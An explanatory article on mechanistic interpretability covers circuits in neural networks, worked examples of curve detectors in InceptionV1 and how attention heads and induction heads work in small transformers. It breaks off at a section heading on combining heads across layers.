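# Circuits in neural networks: finding and testing the parts that carry out a recognisable function

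## Neurons, features and circuits

An artificial neural network is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from numbers set in training, not from instructions that a programmer wrote. A circuit is a small set of the network's internal units and the connections between them that together carry out a function people can recognise. For example, one circuit in an image classifier detects curves, and another, found in language models, continues a phrase that has already appeared in the text. The search for circuits is part of mechanistic interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines as the study of how a model computes its output by examining its internal numbers. Behavioural testing, by contrast, looks only at the model's inputs and outputs.

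The word "circuit" took on this meaning when *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) proposed studying an image classifier neuron by neuron and weight by weight. Olah and a largely new group of colleagues applied the approach to language models the following year.

### The parts of a network

A neuron takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the total through a simple function. This function is usually ReLU, defined as $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$, which keeps a positive total and replaces a negative one with zero. The result is the neuron's activation. After training, the weights stay fixed while activations vary with the input.

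Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's activations as its input. Many image classifiers also use convolution, which applies the same neuron with the same weights at every position in the image. The weights between two neurons then form a small grid, say 5 by 5, with one cell for each relative position. Activity in the earlier neuron at a given position raises the later neuron's activation if the weight in that cell is positive and lowers it if the weight is negative. InceptionV1, the classifier that Olah and colleagues analysed, has around 10,000 neurons. Distill, the online journal that published their work, described this as a large number but one that a group effort could tackle.

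Modern language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers. That list is the start of the residual stream, a list of numbers at each position in the text that every layer reads from and adds to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself and only holds the sum of everything written to it so far.

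Attention layers and multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers alternate, each adding its output to the residual stream. An attention layer consists of several attention heads that run in parallel, and each head copies information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. Separate weights determine which positions a head draws on and what it copies from them. An MLP layer contains ordinary neurons and processes each position separately. After the last layer, a final set of weights converts the residual stream into logits, one score for each possible next token, and the model turns those scores into probabilities.

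Addition is what makes this design convenient to analyse. At any position,

$$\text{final stream} = \text{token's initial list} + \text{sum of all head outputs} + \text{sum of all MLP outputs},$$

apart from a rescaling step that analysts usually fold into the neighbouring weights. One can therefore ask how much a single head contributed to a single logit. It also means that a layer can pass information directly to any later layer, not just to the next one. Elhage and colleagues express such a long-range link as a "virtual weight", which they obtain by multiplying the output weights of the earlier layer by the input weights of the later one.

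### Features, circuits and three claims

In the glossary of *Zoom In*, a feature is a scalar function of the input, meaning one number for each input. In practice it is a direction in a layer, that is, a weighted combination of the layer's neurons, and often just one neuron. A feature is meaningful if it responds to some property that a person can put into words, such as the presence of a curve or a floppy ear. A circuit is then a subgraph of the network. Its nodes are neurons or directions, its edges join nodes in adjacent layers, and each edge carries the weight that the original network has there. (For two directions $v_1$ and $v_2$ with a weight matrix $W$ between their layers, the edge weight is $v_1 W v_2^{\top}$.)

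Olah and colleagues built three claims on these definitions:

1. Features are the fundamental units of neural networks, and they correspond to directions.
2. Weights connect features into circuits, and people can study and understand these rigorously.
3. Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks. They call this universality.

Olah and colleagues described their claims as "deliberately speculative". They modelled them on three claims about cells that Theodor Schwann made in 1839. Two of Schwann's claims survive in biology, but the third, on how cells form, was badly wrong. Olah and colleagues based their first claim on thousands of hours spent looking at individual neurons, though they also reported neurons with several unrelated triggers, such as one that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. They had only what they called anecdotal evidence for universality.

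One of their examples illustrates what they meant by reading an algorithm off the weights. InceptionV1 has to tell apart about a hundred breeds of dog, and it contains two mirrored sets of neurons, one for dog heads facing left and one for heads facing right. Over three layers each set inhibits the other, which sharpens the contrast between them. Later neurons respond to heads facing either way. A cruder detector that fires at any jumble of eyes, fur and snout could have been enough, and Olah and colleagues were somewhat surprised that training had produced this arrangement instead.

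Researchers have since come to use "feature" and "circuit" more loosely. Barez and colleagues define a feature as any geometric structure in a model's activations that both predicts a concept and causally affects related behaviour, so a feature need not be a single direction. They define a circuit's nodes to include whole attention heads and MLP layers as well as features. A diagram of twenty heads and a diagram of twenty curve-detecting neurons are both called circuits, although each head may be doing several things.

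### A circuit small enough to check by hand

Take a network with three inputs, each 0 or 1, and these hand-set weights:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1), \qquad h_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_3)$$

$$y = h_1 - 2h_2, \qquad z = h_3$$

*Multilayer Perceptrons (MLP)* (Cinar and Gaussier, 2020) reproduces the neurons $h_1$ and $h_2$ from Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville's textbook *Deep Learning*. The output $y$ computes exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one of $x_1$ and $x_2$ is 1, and 0 otherwise.

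| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $y = h_1 - 2h_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Each neuron is easy to interpret. The activation of $h_1$ is the number of inputs that are on. The activation of $h_2$ is above zero only when both inputs are on, and the weight of −2 then cancels the 2 from $h_1$.

The network has eight edges, and six of them form the exclusive-or circuit: $x_1 \to h_1$, $x_2 \to h_1$, $x_1 \to h_2$, $x_2 \to h_2$, $h_1 \to y$ and $h_2 \to y$. The circuit's neurons are $h_1$ and $h_2$, with $x_1$ and $x_2$ as inputs and $y$ as output. The other two edges, $x_3 \to h_3$ and $h_3 \to z$, are not part of the circuit.

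We can check this by ablation, which removes the contribution of part of a network by replacing its activation with zero, an average, or a value from another input. Setting $h_3$ to zero leaves $y$ unchanged in every case, but setting $h_2$ to zero changes $y$ in the last row from the correct value of 0 to 2.

### Two senses of "circuit"

There are two ways to arrive at those six edges, and they do not support the same conclusions.

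One is to read the weights. No path leads from $x_3$ to $y$, so we can tell without running the network that $x_3$ never affects $y$. The weights also determine what happens on inputs other than 0 and 1. Write $s$ for $x_1 + x_2$. Then $y$ is 0 when $s$ is negative, equals $s$ between 0 and 1, and equals $2 - s$ above 1. Inputs of 2 and 1 would give −1, which is not exclusive-or in any ordinary sense. A circuit read from the weights in this way describes what happens on every input, including those its name doesn't fit.

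The other way starts from a behaviour. The analyst chooses a set of inputs that exercise it, then looks for a small subgraph that reproduces the network's output on those inputs when everything else is ablated. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) describes the aim as finding a minimal circuit that is sufficient for the behaviour. Most circuit research on language models now uses the word "circuit" in this sense. The inputs can be a large set of prompts that all use one capability or, in a second line of work that Barez and colleagues describe, a single prompt.

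The circuit an analyst finds can depend on the inputs they choose. Suppose the analyst of the small network collects only the first three rows of the table. On those rows $h_2$ is always zero, so three edges ($x_1 \to h_1$, $x_2 \to h_1$ and $h_1 \to y$) reproduce $y$ exactly. The analyst would report a circuit that adds its inputs, or perhaps one that computes "or". Both descriptions fit those three rows but fail on the fourth.

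The same risk is harder to spot in real tasks. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) points out that a task such as "addition" is a human concept with no formal specification, so a dataset has to stand in for it. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) defines a circuit relative to both a model and a stated set of inputs. Under that definition some circuit always exists, even if only a trivial one, so showing that a circuit exists is not a discovery. According to Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, success on the chosen inputs does not identify a single mechanism either. The same weight can also take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each, as *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) notes, so a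 circuit found on one kind of text may not show everything its weights do.

It might seem, then, that one should always read the weights. In a transformer that is hard to do, because how much a head copies from each position depends on the text. Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, work with transcoders, which are second networks trained to imitate an MLP layer by means of a large set of features, only a few of them active at a time. The direct influence of one such feature on a later one at the same token is a product:

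$$\text{influence} = \underbrace{\text{activation of the earlier feature}}_{\text{changes with the input}} \times \underbrace{\text{connection strength}}_{\text{fixed by the weights}}$$

Researchers can compute the connection strength from the weights without running the model on any text. But many features depend on context, and Golimblevskaia and colleagues found that strong connections in the weights do not always hold across contexts. So when they infer from the weights that a token activates a feature, they run the model on that token and discard the inference if the feature does not activate.

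A study can also use both approaches. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) uses only the fixed weights of vision transformers, which treat patches of an image as tokens, to draw a graph of their concepts. It also extracts separate circuits for individual images.

### Probes and pruned networks

Two other techniques produce results that are easy to mistake for circuits. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property of the input from a model's activations. If it succeeds, the information is present in those activations, but the model may not use it. In the small network above, a probe on the three hidden neurons could recover $x_3$ without error, since $h_3$ is a copy of it, but $x_3$ plays no part in computing $y$. Barez and colleagues add that a probe may detect something merely correlated with the property, and that a sufficiently powerful probe can score well by exploiting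 noise.

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) shows that a probe can flag parts of a model that do not affect its answer and miss parts that do. Huang and Chang further trained a 12-layer vision transformer to count black squares and rectangles, up to ten per image, until it made no errors. In the final layers, probes could read the total count from the image patches that contained objects with over 90% accuracy. But when Huang and Chang copied the activations of such a patch from an image with one count into the model's run on an image with another, the answer did not change. In the middle layers, probes recovered the count poorly from the same patches, yet copying a patch's activations could flip the answer from 1 to 2. The study covered one model and artificial images, with 20 image pairs for the copying test, so it gives little evidence of how often probes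 mislead elsewhere. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) describes a similar result from earlier work on language. In 2021, Elazar and colleagues removed the information that a probe had identified and found that a probe's accuracy need not track how much the information mattered to the task.

Pruning a network means deleting weights it can do without. *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2018) showed that pruning can uncover small subnetworks which, trained on their own, match the accuracy of the full network. Some later authors use the term "weight circuits" for compact subnetworks of this kind that serve a particular task. *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (2026) traces this usage to the lottery ticket work.

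A subnetwork found by pruning resembles a circuit in the behavioural sense, because both are small and preserve performance, but it may lack an explanation of what its parts do. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) describes two steps, first finding a minimal subgraph and then giving each piece an explanation that people can follow. Pruning alone completes at most the first step.

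Removing most of a network's weights does not necessarily make it easier to interpret. In *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, Frankle and Bau (2019) repeatedly deleted a fifth of the remaining weights in ResNet-50, an image classifier, and retrained it. After each round, they counted the neurons whose activity matched a labelled concept such as a colour, a texture or an object. Accuracy did not fall until only 16.8% of the weights were left, and the number of interpretable neurons stayed about the same over that range.

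Later work had more success by imposing sparsity throughout training. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes language models trained with the great majority of their weights at zero. Their circuits for particular tasks were roughly 16 times smaller than those of ordinary models with the same loss, and many neurons in these circuits had simple meanings, such as how deeply a list is nested. However, forcing more weights to zero made the models worse at predicting text when the total number of parameters was held fixed.

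## Curve detectors in a vision model

InceptionV1 contains ten neurons that respond to curves, all in mixed3b, the network's fifth layer. They respond most to curved lines and edges with a radius of around 60 pixels. Each prefers a different orientation, and together they cover the full circle. One fires at an arch, for example, and another at the same arch turned on its side. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, calls curve detectors "likely the best characterised neurons" in the model. Nick Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In*, did most of the work of characterising them, with Olah and others. In 2020 the group described how the neurons behave, and *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) explains how the network builds them.

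They chose curves because curves fall between simple edges and complex features such as ears, cars or faces. Most researchers accepted that the first layers of a vision model detect edges, but many doubted reports of neurons that detect the complex features. Curves are also easy to draw artificially, and the layer mixed3b is close enough to the input that one can follow every connection back to the pixels. InceptionV1 is trained only to sort photographs into categories, so its training does not reward it for detecting curves.

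Other neurons in mixed3b are closely related to these ten. In *Branch Specialization*, Voss and colleagues (2021) count 30 curve-related neurons among the layer's 480, including detectors for circles, spirals and S-shapes. All 30 are in one branch of the layer, a group of 96 neurons that uses 5-by-5 convolutions. Voss and colleagues put the probability of this happening by chance below 1 in 10²⁰.

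### Four claims and the evidence for them

The statement that a neuron detects curves can mean several things, and some of them are much easier to show than others. Cammarata and colleagues separated four claims:

- Causality: the neuron responds to curves, and not to something else that tends to appear alongside them.
- Generality: it responds to many kinds of curve, over a wide range of radii and regardless of colour, brightness or texture.
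- Purity: it has no meaningful second function.
- Family: the curve neurons together cover all orientations.

Olah and colleagues list seven kinds of evidence for a feature. None is specific to curves, and several come from standard methods in the neuroscience of vision.

| Evidence | What the researchers do | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Feature visualisation | Generate an image that makes the neuron fire as strongly as possible | Do curves cause the firing? |
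| Dataset examples | Look at photographs that activate the neuron to different degrees | Does it fire at anything else? |
| Synthetic examples | Draw curves and vary one property at a time | How wide a range of curves makes it fire? |
| Joint tuning | Rotate an image and record the whole family | Do the neurons cover every orientation? |
| Implementation | Read the weights that lead into the neuron | Do the weights amount to a method for detecting curves? |
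| Use | Read the weights that lead out of it | Does it feed detectors of curved things? |
| Handwritten circuit | Set weights by hand and compare the result | Is the explanation good enough to rebuild the neuron? |

Cammarata and colleagues based the causality claim partly on feature visualisation. This method starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to increase one neuron's activation, so everything in the final image is there because it made the neuron fire more. For the curve neurons, the result was always a curve, even when the researchers added a term that rewarded varied images.

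Later work has weakened this argument. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) built a circuit of six units into InceptionV1 whose output unit responds to feathers in photographs but whose visualisation shows a doughnut. One of the six units is a classifier that distinguishes photographs from the artificial images that arise during visualisation, and it switches the circuit between the two behaviours. When Geirhos and colleagues scrambled the visualisations of the whole last layer in this way, the model's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. Nobody had tampered with the curve neurons, but Geirhos and colleagues also found that in unmodified networks visualisations pass through largely different paths from photographs. A visualisation that shows a curve is good evidence that a curve can make the neuron fire, but finding out what makes it fire in practice requires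 looking at its responses to photographs and at its weights.

For the photographs, Cammarata and colleagues focused on one neuron, 3b:379, because some of the work had to be done by hand. Before the ReLU, its activation averages about −200, and it fires in about 11% of cases. Strong activations are exponentially rarer than weak ones, so the sample included a fixed number of images from each band of activation to represent the strong ones well. Cammarata sorted over 800 images into four groups without seeing how strongly each one activated the neuron: curves in the neuron's preferred orientation, imperfect curves, images with no curve, and curves more than 45 degrees away from the preferred orientation.

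The labels separated cleanly by activation. The strongest responses came from curves like the one in the neuron's visualisation, and weak positive responses came from arcs that were too flat or at a slightly wrong angle. Images near zero mostly contained straight lines or no arcs at all. The most negative values came from curves facing another way. This is the main evidence for purity, at least for strong activations.

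Many of the images that excite 3b:379 most are clocks, so the neuron could be responding to an object that contains curves rather than to the curves themselves. To check this, the researchers computed how much each neuron in the previous layer, mixed3a, had contributed to the response by multiplying its activation by a weight. They then generated pictures of what the contributing neurons jointly respond to, and these showed the curved rim of the clock.

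Testing whether the neurons respond to curves in general requires more control than photographs allow, so the researchers drew their own images. Simple drawn curves raised activations to as much as 24 standard deviations above the dataset average. The neurons responded to curves with a wide range of radii, whether or not the shape was filled or coloured. They also responded somewhat to straight edges within a narrow band of angles, which makes sense because a straight edge can be seen as a curve of infinite radius.

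That last result could mean that the neurons respond to any shape with the right orientation. Cammarata and colleagues tested this with angles, each made of two straight lines. A neuron responded when either line matched the tangent of its preferred curve, and most strongly when both roughly did. They then rounded the corner in steps, and the maximum response increased with each step. So an angle activates a curve neuron as a poor approximation to a curve.

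The claim that curve neurons form a family rests on how they respond to rotated images. As photographs that activate one curve neuron are gradually rotated, its response fades and that of the next neuron in the family grows. Plotted against angle, each neuron's response is a bell-shaped bump. Tests with drawn curves showed that the bumps are unevenly spaced, with two large gaps on one side of the circle of orientations and smaller gaps on the other. "Double curve" neurons, which respond to two different orientations, partly fill these gaps. Gorton later found additional curve detectors there by using a sparse autoencoder to look for features spread over several neurons.

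### How the network builds a curve detector

The layers before mixed3b assemble curves from smaller pieces. Neurons in the first layer respond to edges at particular angles and positions. In the second layer, neurons combine several of these, so that it matters less exactly where the edge is or which side of it is darker. The third layer has the first line detectors, along with tiny curve detectors pieced together from short edges. Mixed3a, the fourth layer, contains early curve detectors, and mixed3b combines these with line detectors to make the ten neurons described above. (*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports a similar progression from lines to curves in a vision transformer.)

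The last step is the easiest to follow. Let $a_i(p)$ be the activation of neuron $i$ in mixed3a at position $p$ in the image. A curve neuron in mixed3b computes, before its ReLU,

$$z(p) = b + \sum_i \sum_d W_i(d)\, a_i(p + d),$$

where $b$ is the bias and $d$ runs over the 25 cells of a 5-by-5 grid centred on $p$. Each earlier neuron has its own grid of weights $W_i$.

Olah and colleagues looked at the grid of weights that connects an early curve detector to a full curve detector of the same orientation. The positive weights form a curve, with small negative weights or zeros around them. The full detector therefore activates more strongly when the early detector finds a short piece of matching curve, which they call a "tangent curve", at each point along the larger one. When the early detector has the opposite orientation, the weights along the curve are negative.

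A simplified grid shows the effect. These numbers are invented, but the arrangement follows the one Olah and colleagues describe. For a full detector whose preferred shape is an arch, let the weights from the early arch detector be

$$W_{\text{same}} = \begin{pmatrix} -0.2 & 1 & 1 & 1 & -0.2 \\ 1 & -0.2 & -0.2 & -0.2 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

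and let the bias be −2. If the image contains an arch, the early detector is active at all five positive cells. With an activation of 1 at each, the total is $5 - 2 = 3$, and the neuron fires. A straight line along the top row might activate the early detector weakly, say 0.3 in each of the five cells. That gives $0.3 \times 2.6 - 2 = -1.22$, which the ReLU turns into zero. Now suppose that the early detector for the opposite orientation has weights of −1 in the same five cells and is fully active at three of them. Then the total is $-3 - 2 = -5$, well below zero. This matches what Cammarata found in the photographs, where curves facing the wrong way produced the most negative values.

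When an early detector's orientation is close but not identical to the full detector's, the positive weights connecting the two are often stronger at one end of the curve. The curve's tangent changes direction along its length, so the slightly tilted early detector fits that end better.

Curve detectors in the third and fourth layers respond weakly to curves 180 degrees away from their preferred orientation. Cammarata and colleagues call these responses echoes. The detectors in mixed3b have no echoes, and the inhibition may also explain this difference, since negative weights from opposite orientations should remove them.

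In the layer after mixed3b, neurons that detect circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature take input from the curve detectors. This use is evidence that the curve detectors detect curves, since a circle detector would be unlikely to use them if they mainly detected something else.

Olah and colleagues calculate the 5-by-5 grids from two sets of weights. InceptionV1 first reduces mixed3a's output to a smaller number of channels and then applies the 5-by-5 convolution. They multiply the weights of these two steps together, ignoring the ReLU between them. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) recommends this kind of shortcut but also gives a case where it misleads. Some neurons in mixed3b detect the boundary between a finely textured area and a smooth one, whichever side the fine texture is on. Fine texture excites such a neuron along one path and inhibits it along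 another. Multiplying the weights through both paths makes the two effects cancel, so the fine-texture detectors two layers back seem to have no influence. The researchers do not report a cancellation like this for curves, but it is a reason to check readings of the weights against actual responses, as they did.

### Rotated copies

The curve detectors are roughly rotated copies of one another, so explaining one explains much of how the others work. Each detector's weights rotate with the orientation it responds to. If the detector for an arch has positive weights in the shape of an arch, the detector for the same curve turned by 90 degrees has positive weights in that turned shape, and its inputs come from early detectors that are also turned by 90 degrees.

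The mathematical name for this property is equivariance. A function $f$ is equivariant under a transformation $g$ if

$$f(g \cdot x) = g \cdot f(x).$$

Here $x$ is an image and $f(x)$ is the list of ten activations at one position. On the left side of the equation, $g$ rotates the image around that position, and on the right it moves each activation to the neuron whose preferred orientation is rotated by the same amount. Rotating the image therefore has the same effect as reordering the activations. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) say in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* that the curve detectors satisfy this definition at least approximately.

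They trace this to a symmetry in the weights. If $T$ rotates a neuron's preferred orientation, then approximately

$$W_{a \to b} = W_{T(a) \to T(b)},$$

with the grid itself turned by the same angle. Take four early curve detectors and four full ones, each set spaced 90 degrees apart. There are sixteen grids between them. Under exact symmetry, only the difference in orientation between the two neurons matters, and there are four possible differences: 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. Four grids would then be enough to work out all sixteen. Olah and colleagues chose their four examples for clean weights and even spacing, and they note that other families have missing members or neurons with slightly different wiring. Treating a family as exactly symmetric could therefore hide real exceptions.

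Olah and colleagues also predicted that if rotated copies are a natural solution, a network forced to have them should learn similar features. They trained a model loosely based on InceptionV1 in which half of the neurons had to come in sixteen rotated versions and the other half had to ignore rotation. It learned curve detectors in its version of mixed3b, as well as detectors for object boundaries and for partings in fur. Because the rotation was built in, the support for the prediction comes from the fact that the features being rotated were the familiar ones. This evidence is still fairly loose, since the researchers judged the resemblance by eye and their untuned model had "abysmal" accuracy.

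Researchers have since found ways to look for such symmetries automatically. Gorton (2024), in *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, trained a second network on mixed3b's responses to images turned through sixteen angles and also mirrored. The network had to reconstruct the responses to all the other views from the response to a single unrotated view. In the features it learned, a curve detector's response pattern repeated only after a full turn, whereas a line detector's repeated after 180 degrees, as one would expect from the geometry of curves and lines. The method found this without anyone picking out the family beforehand.

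*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, including Cammarata, 2026) questions whether the ten neurons are the right units to count. It uses a method that looks for small groups of directions instead of single ones. One group remained active for curves at every orientation. As a drawn curve turns through 360 degrees, the group's activations trace a closed loop, and each of the original neurons responds to only part of it. About 59% of the variation along the loop follows a pattern that repeats once per full turn, 18% one that repeats twice, and 12% one that repeats three times. On this account, the network represents orientation as a continuous quantity, which the neurons sample coarsely and with gaps. The claim that the neurons form a family still holds in a modified form, but the number of members seems partly accidental.

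### Rebuilding the detectors by hand

It is easy to invent a plausible explanation for a grid of weights, so the researchers also tested theirs by trying to build curve detectors from it. Olah made the first version of this artificial network and Cammarata extended it. They set all the weights themselves instead of copying them from InceptionV1. In a conference talk, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah (2020) said that the reconstruction covered hundreds of neurons over five layers and that a small Python program filled in the weights. The circuit has around 50,000 parameters, but a short set of rules can generate them because they are repetitive and symmetrical.

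*Curve Circuits* compares the two sets of neurons on drawn curves of many radii and orientations. The artificial neurons approximate the natural ones across that range. This match is stronger evidence than a good description of the weights, because the artificial detectors could have failed if the researchers had misunderstood or left out any step.

The test shows that the mechanism is sufficient to produce curve detection, but not that the ten natural neurons do nothing else. Those neurons behave most predictably on drawn curves, and the hand-built network lacked their robustness to colour and texture. Some of the weights missing from the reconstruction presumably provide that robustness, and others may do things that drawn curves don't reveal.

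### Where the account is incomplete

Weak activations are the main difficulty for purity. When 3b:379 fires strongly, a curve is almost always present, but strong firing is too rare to see on an ordinary plot of how often each activation occurs. The neuron fires weakly or not at all on most of the images that Cammarata would have labelled as curves, because far more images fall in that range. For this reason the researchers did not report the usual measures of a detector's accuracy.

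They weighted each level of activation by its size instead. An activation of 500 that occurs once in 10,000 cases then counts as much as an activation of 5 that occurs once in 100, since both add 0.05 to the average. By this measure, images labelled as curves or imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the neuron's expected activation.

Cammarata and colleagues suggest that these were labelling errors or noisy images that made the neuron misfire. Some of the images did contain faint curves that Cammarata had missed, partly because looking at hundreds of curves produces afterimages. The researchers found these curves by generating pictures of the contributions from mixed3a, and they called the neuron a superhuman curve detector in such cases. This check is not fully independent, because the largest contributions come from early curve and line detectors, so the pictures would tend to contain curves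 even if the neuron had fired by mistake. A second person labelling the same images would have been a better test. The evidence for purity is good for strong activations but inconclusive for weak ones.

The neurons are also sensitive to barely visible changes in a drawn curve's orientation or radius, which can shift the activation by several standard deviations. Cammarata and colleagues saw similar behaviour in edge detectors as early as the second layer, and they expected that unrestricted changes to the pixels could produce worse cases. The smooth bell-shaped response to rotation is therefore an average, and it does not predict the response to each image very precisely.

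Then there is an effect that nobody has explained. Curve neurons respond slightly more when short lines cross the curve at right angles, like the teeth of a comb, and the researchers call this combing. It also occurs in line detectors and in models trained on photographs of places. They offer several possible reasons:

- Many curves in photographs really do have such lines, for example wheels with spokes and clock faces with marks.
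- The neurons may also help to detect fur.
- Perpendicular lines may increase the contrast between the curve and its surroundings.
- Combing may be a by-product of the way the network suppresses repeating textures, with no use of its own.

The researchers did not favour any of these explanations. Which one is correct matters for purity, because if the curve neurons help to detect fur, they have a second function.

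One neuron in the next layer, 4a:406, is easy to mislabel. In tests with drawn curves, it looks like a detector for upward-facing curves, with some puzzling extra responses at two other angles. But in photographs, it fires at the rims of cups and pans seen at an angle. Cammarata and colleagues concluded that it is better described as a detector of tilted circles in three dimensions, though they acknowledged that this decision involved some judgement. If they had relied on drawings alone, they would have classed it with the curve detectors and treated the extra responses as noise.

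Finally, the circuit leaves out many small weights. It covers the few large connections of each curve neuron that make sense, but not the many weaker ones, which the researchers did not examine. Voss, Cammarata and colleagues say they don't know how much the weaker weights matter, and note that neurons with several unrelated triggers give some reason to think the answer could be important. Olah and colleagues also accept that their seven kinds of evidence do not rule out a rare second cause of firing.

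None of the seven measures how much the curve neurons contribute to InceptionV1's final answers, either. That would require changing the network and seeing what goes wrong. Olah reported one such test on a different circuit, in which removing a detector for right-facing heads and necks made the model misclassify right-facing animals.

Cammarata and colleagues expected to understand the curve family in about a week, but it took them months. They said that they had grasped the basics at first glance and spent most of the time on details and new methods, some of which would be useful for other neurons. Olah said in his talk that by mid-2020 the team thought it understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well from quicker inspection, including around 80% of those in the early layers.

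## How induction heads work

The weights of attention heads are harder to read than those of InceptionV1 because the heads draw on different positions in different texts. Elhage and colleagues worked out a way to read them in small transformers with at most two attention layers and no MLP layers. In the two-layer models they discovered induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it. If a text has already mentioned "Mrs Dursley" and "Mrs" comes up again, an induction head raises the logit of "Dursley".

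### Where a head attends and what it copies

At each position $i$ the residual stream holds a list of numbers $x_i$, with 768 entries in most of these models. From it a head computes three shorter lists of 64 numbers: a query $W_Q x_i$, a key $W_K x_i$ and a value $W_V x_i$. To get a score for a pair of positions, the head multiplies the query at position $i$ by the key at an earlier position $j$ (or at $i$ itself), entry by entry, and adds up the products:

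$$s_{ij} = (W_Q x_i)^\top (W_K x_j) = x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j, \qquad W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K.$$

The softmax function turns the scores into shares of attention that add up to 1:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k \le i} e^{s_{ik}}}.$$

The head then averages the values using these shares, and a fourth matrix, $W_O$, converts the 64 numbers back into 768. At position $i$ the head therefore adds this to the residual stream:

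$$\sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j, \qquad W_{OV} = W_O W_V.$$

So the four matrices act only in two pairs. $W_{QK}$ determines where the head attends, and $W_{OV}$ determines what it copies from there. To show that the two can be studied separately, Elhage and colleagues suggest a thought experiment in which one runs an attention-only model once, records every head's attention shares, then runs it again with those shares held fixed. On the second run, the logits are a linear function of the tokens.

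$W_{QK}$ and $W_{OV}$ are still hard to read because the individual entries of the residual stream have no meaning of their own. Rotating the whole stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. To make the two matrices readable, we can multiply each by the weights that connect the stream to tokens.

| Symbol | What it is |
|---|---|
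| $t_i$ | The token at position $i$, as a list with a 1 for that token and 0 for every other token in the vocabulary |
| $W_E$ | The embedding matrix, which turns a token into its initial list, so that $x_i = W_E t_i$ before the first layer |
| $W_U$ | The unembedding matrix, which turns the final residual stream into logits |
| $W_E^\top W_{QK} W_E$ | The query-key (QK) circuit of a first-layer head: for each pair of tokens, the score when one is the current token and the other comes earlier |
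| $W_U W_{OV} W_E$ | The output-value (OV) circuit: for each pair of tokens, how much full attention to one raises the logit of the other |

Both combined matrices have a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. With about 50,000 tokens, each matrix has 2.5 billion entries, but each entry now has a definite meaning. The table leaves out information about position, which in these models enters only the queries and keys. Position can therefore affect where a head attends, but it never becomes part of the residual stream.

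### What one layer can do

Without the attention layers, only $W_U W_E$ remains, which predicts the next token from the current one alone. At best, it can learn bigram statistics, meaning how often each token follows each other token in the training text. For example, it can learn that "Obama" often follows "Barack".

With one attention layer, the final stream at position $i$ is $W_E t_i$ plus the outputs of the heads. Multiplying this sum by $W_U$ gives

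$$\text{logits}_i = W_U W_E\, t_i + \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij}\; W_U W^h_{OV} W_E\, t_j,$$

where $h$ runs over the heads. Elhage and colleagues call this step path expansion. It replaces a product of layers with a sum of paths, each running from an input token to the logits. The first term is the direct path, which skips the heads and can only supply bigrams. Each of the other terms goes through a single head.

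A head's term involves three tokens, since the QK circuit links the current token to an earlier one and the OV circuit links the earlier one to a possible next token. Elhage and colleagues call such a triple a skip-trigram. In "keep … in mind", the earlier token is "keep", the current token is "in" and the head raises the logit of "mind". Some skip-trigrams they found make sense only with outside knowledge. For example, one head favoured "nes" after "Israel" and a later "K", which fits the start of "Knesset", the name of the Israeli parliament.

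Most heads in the one-layer models copied. Such a head makes the token it attends to more likely to come next, and it attends mainly to tokens that would plausibly follow the current one. These heads also make predictable mistakes. A head that promotes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also promote "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because neither of its two matrices links "in" to "mind".

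A list of skip-trigrams doesn't completely describe a one-layer model, however. A head's attention shares add up to 1, so attending more to one token means attending less to the others. Suppose a head gives "not" a score of 10 and "good" a score of 3, and that attending to "not" has no effect on the logits. The head copies "good" in most texts, but if "not" is also present, "good" gets less than a thousandth of the attention and the copying stops. No sum of fixed skip-trigram effects can behave like this. Elhage and colleagues mention this dependence on other tokens only in a footnote. A large entry therefore shows what a head can do, but how much the head does it depends on the rest of the text.

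Even with this extra flexibility, these heads lack information that a model needs to continue a repeated phrase. A head can copy an earlier token that usually follows the current token in the training text, but it can't determine whether that token followed an earlier occurrence of the current token in this text.

### How heads in different layers combine

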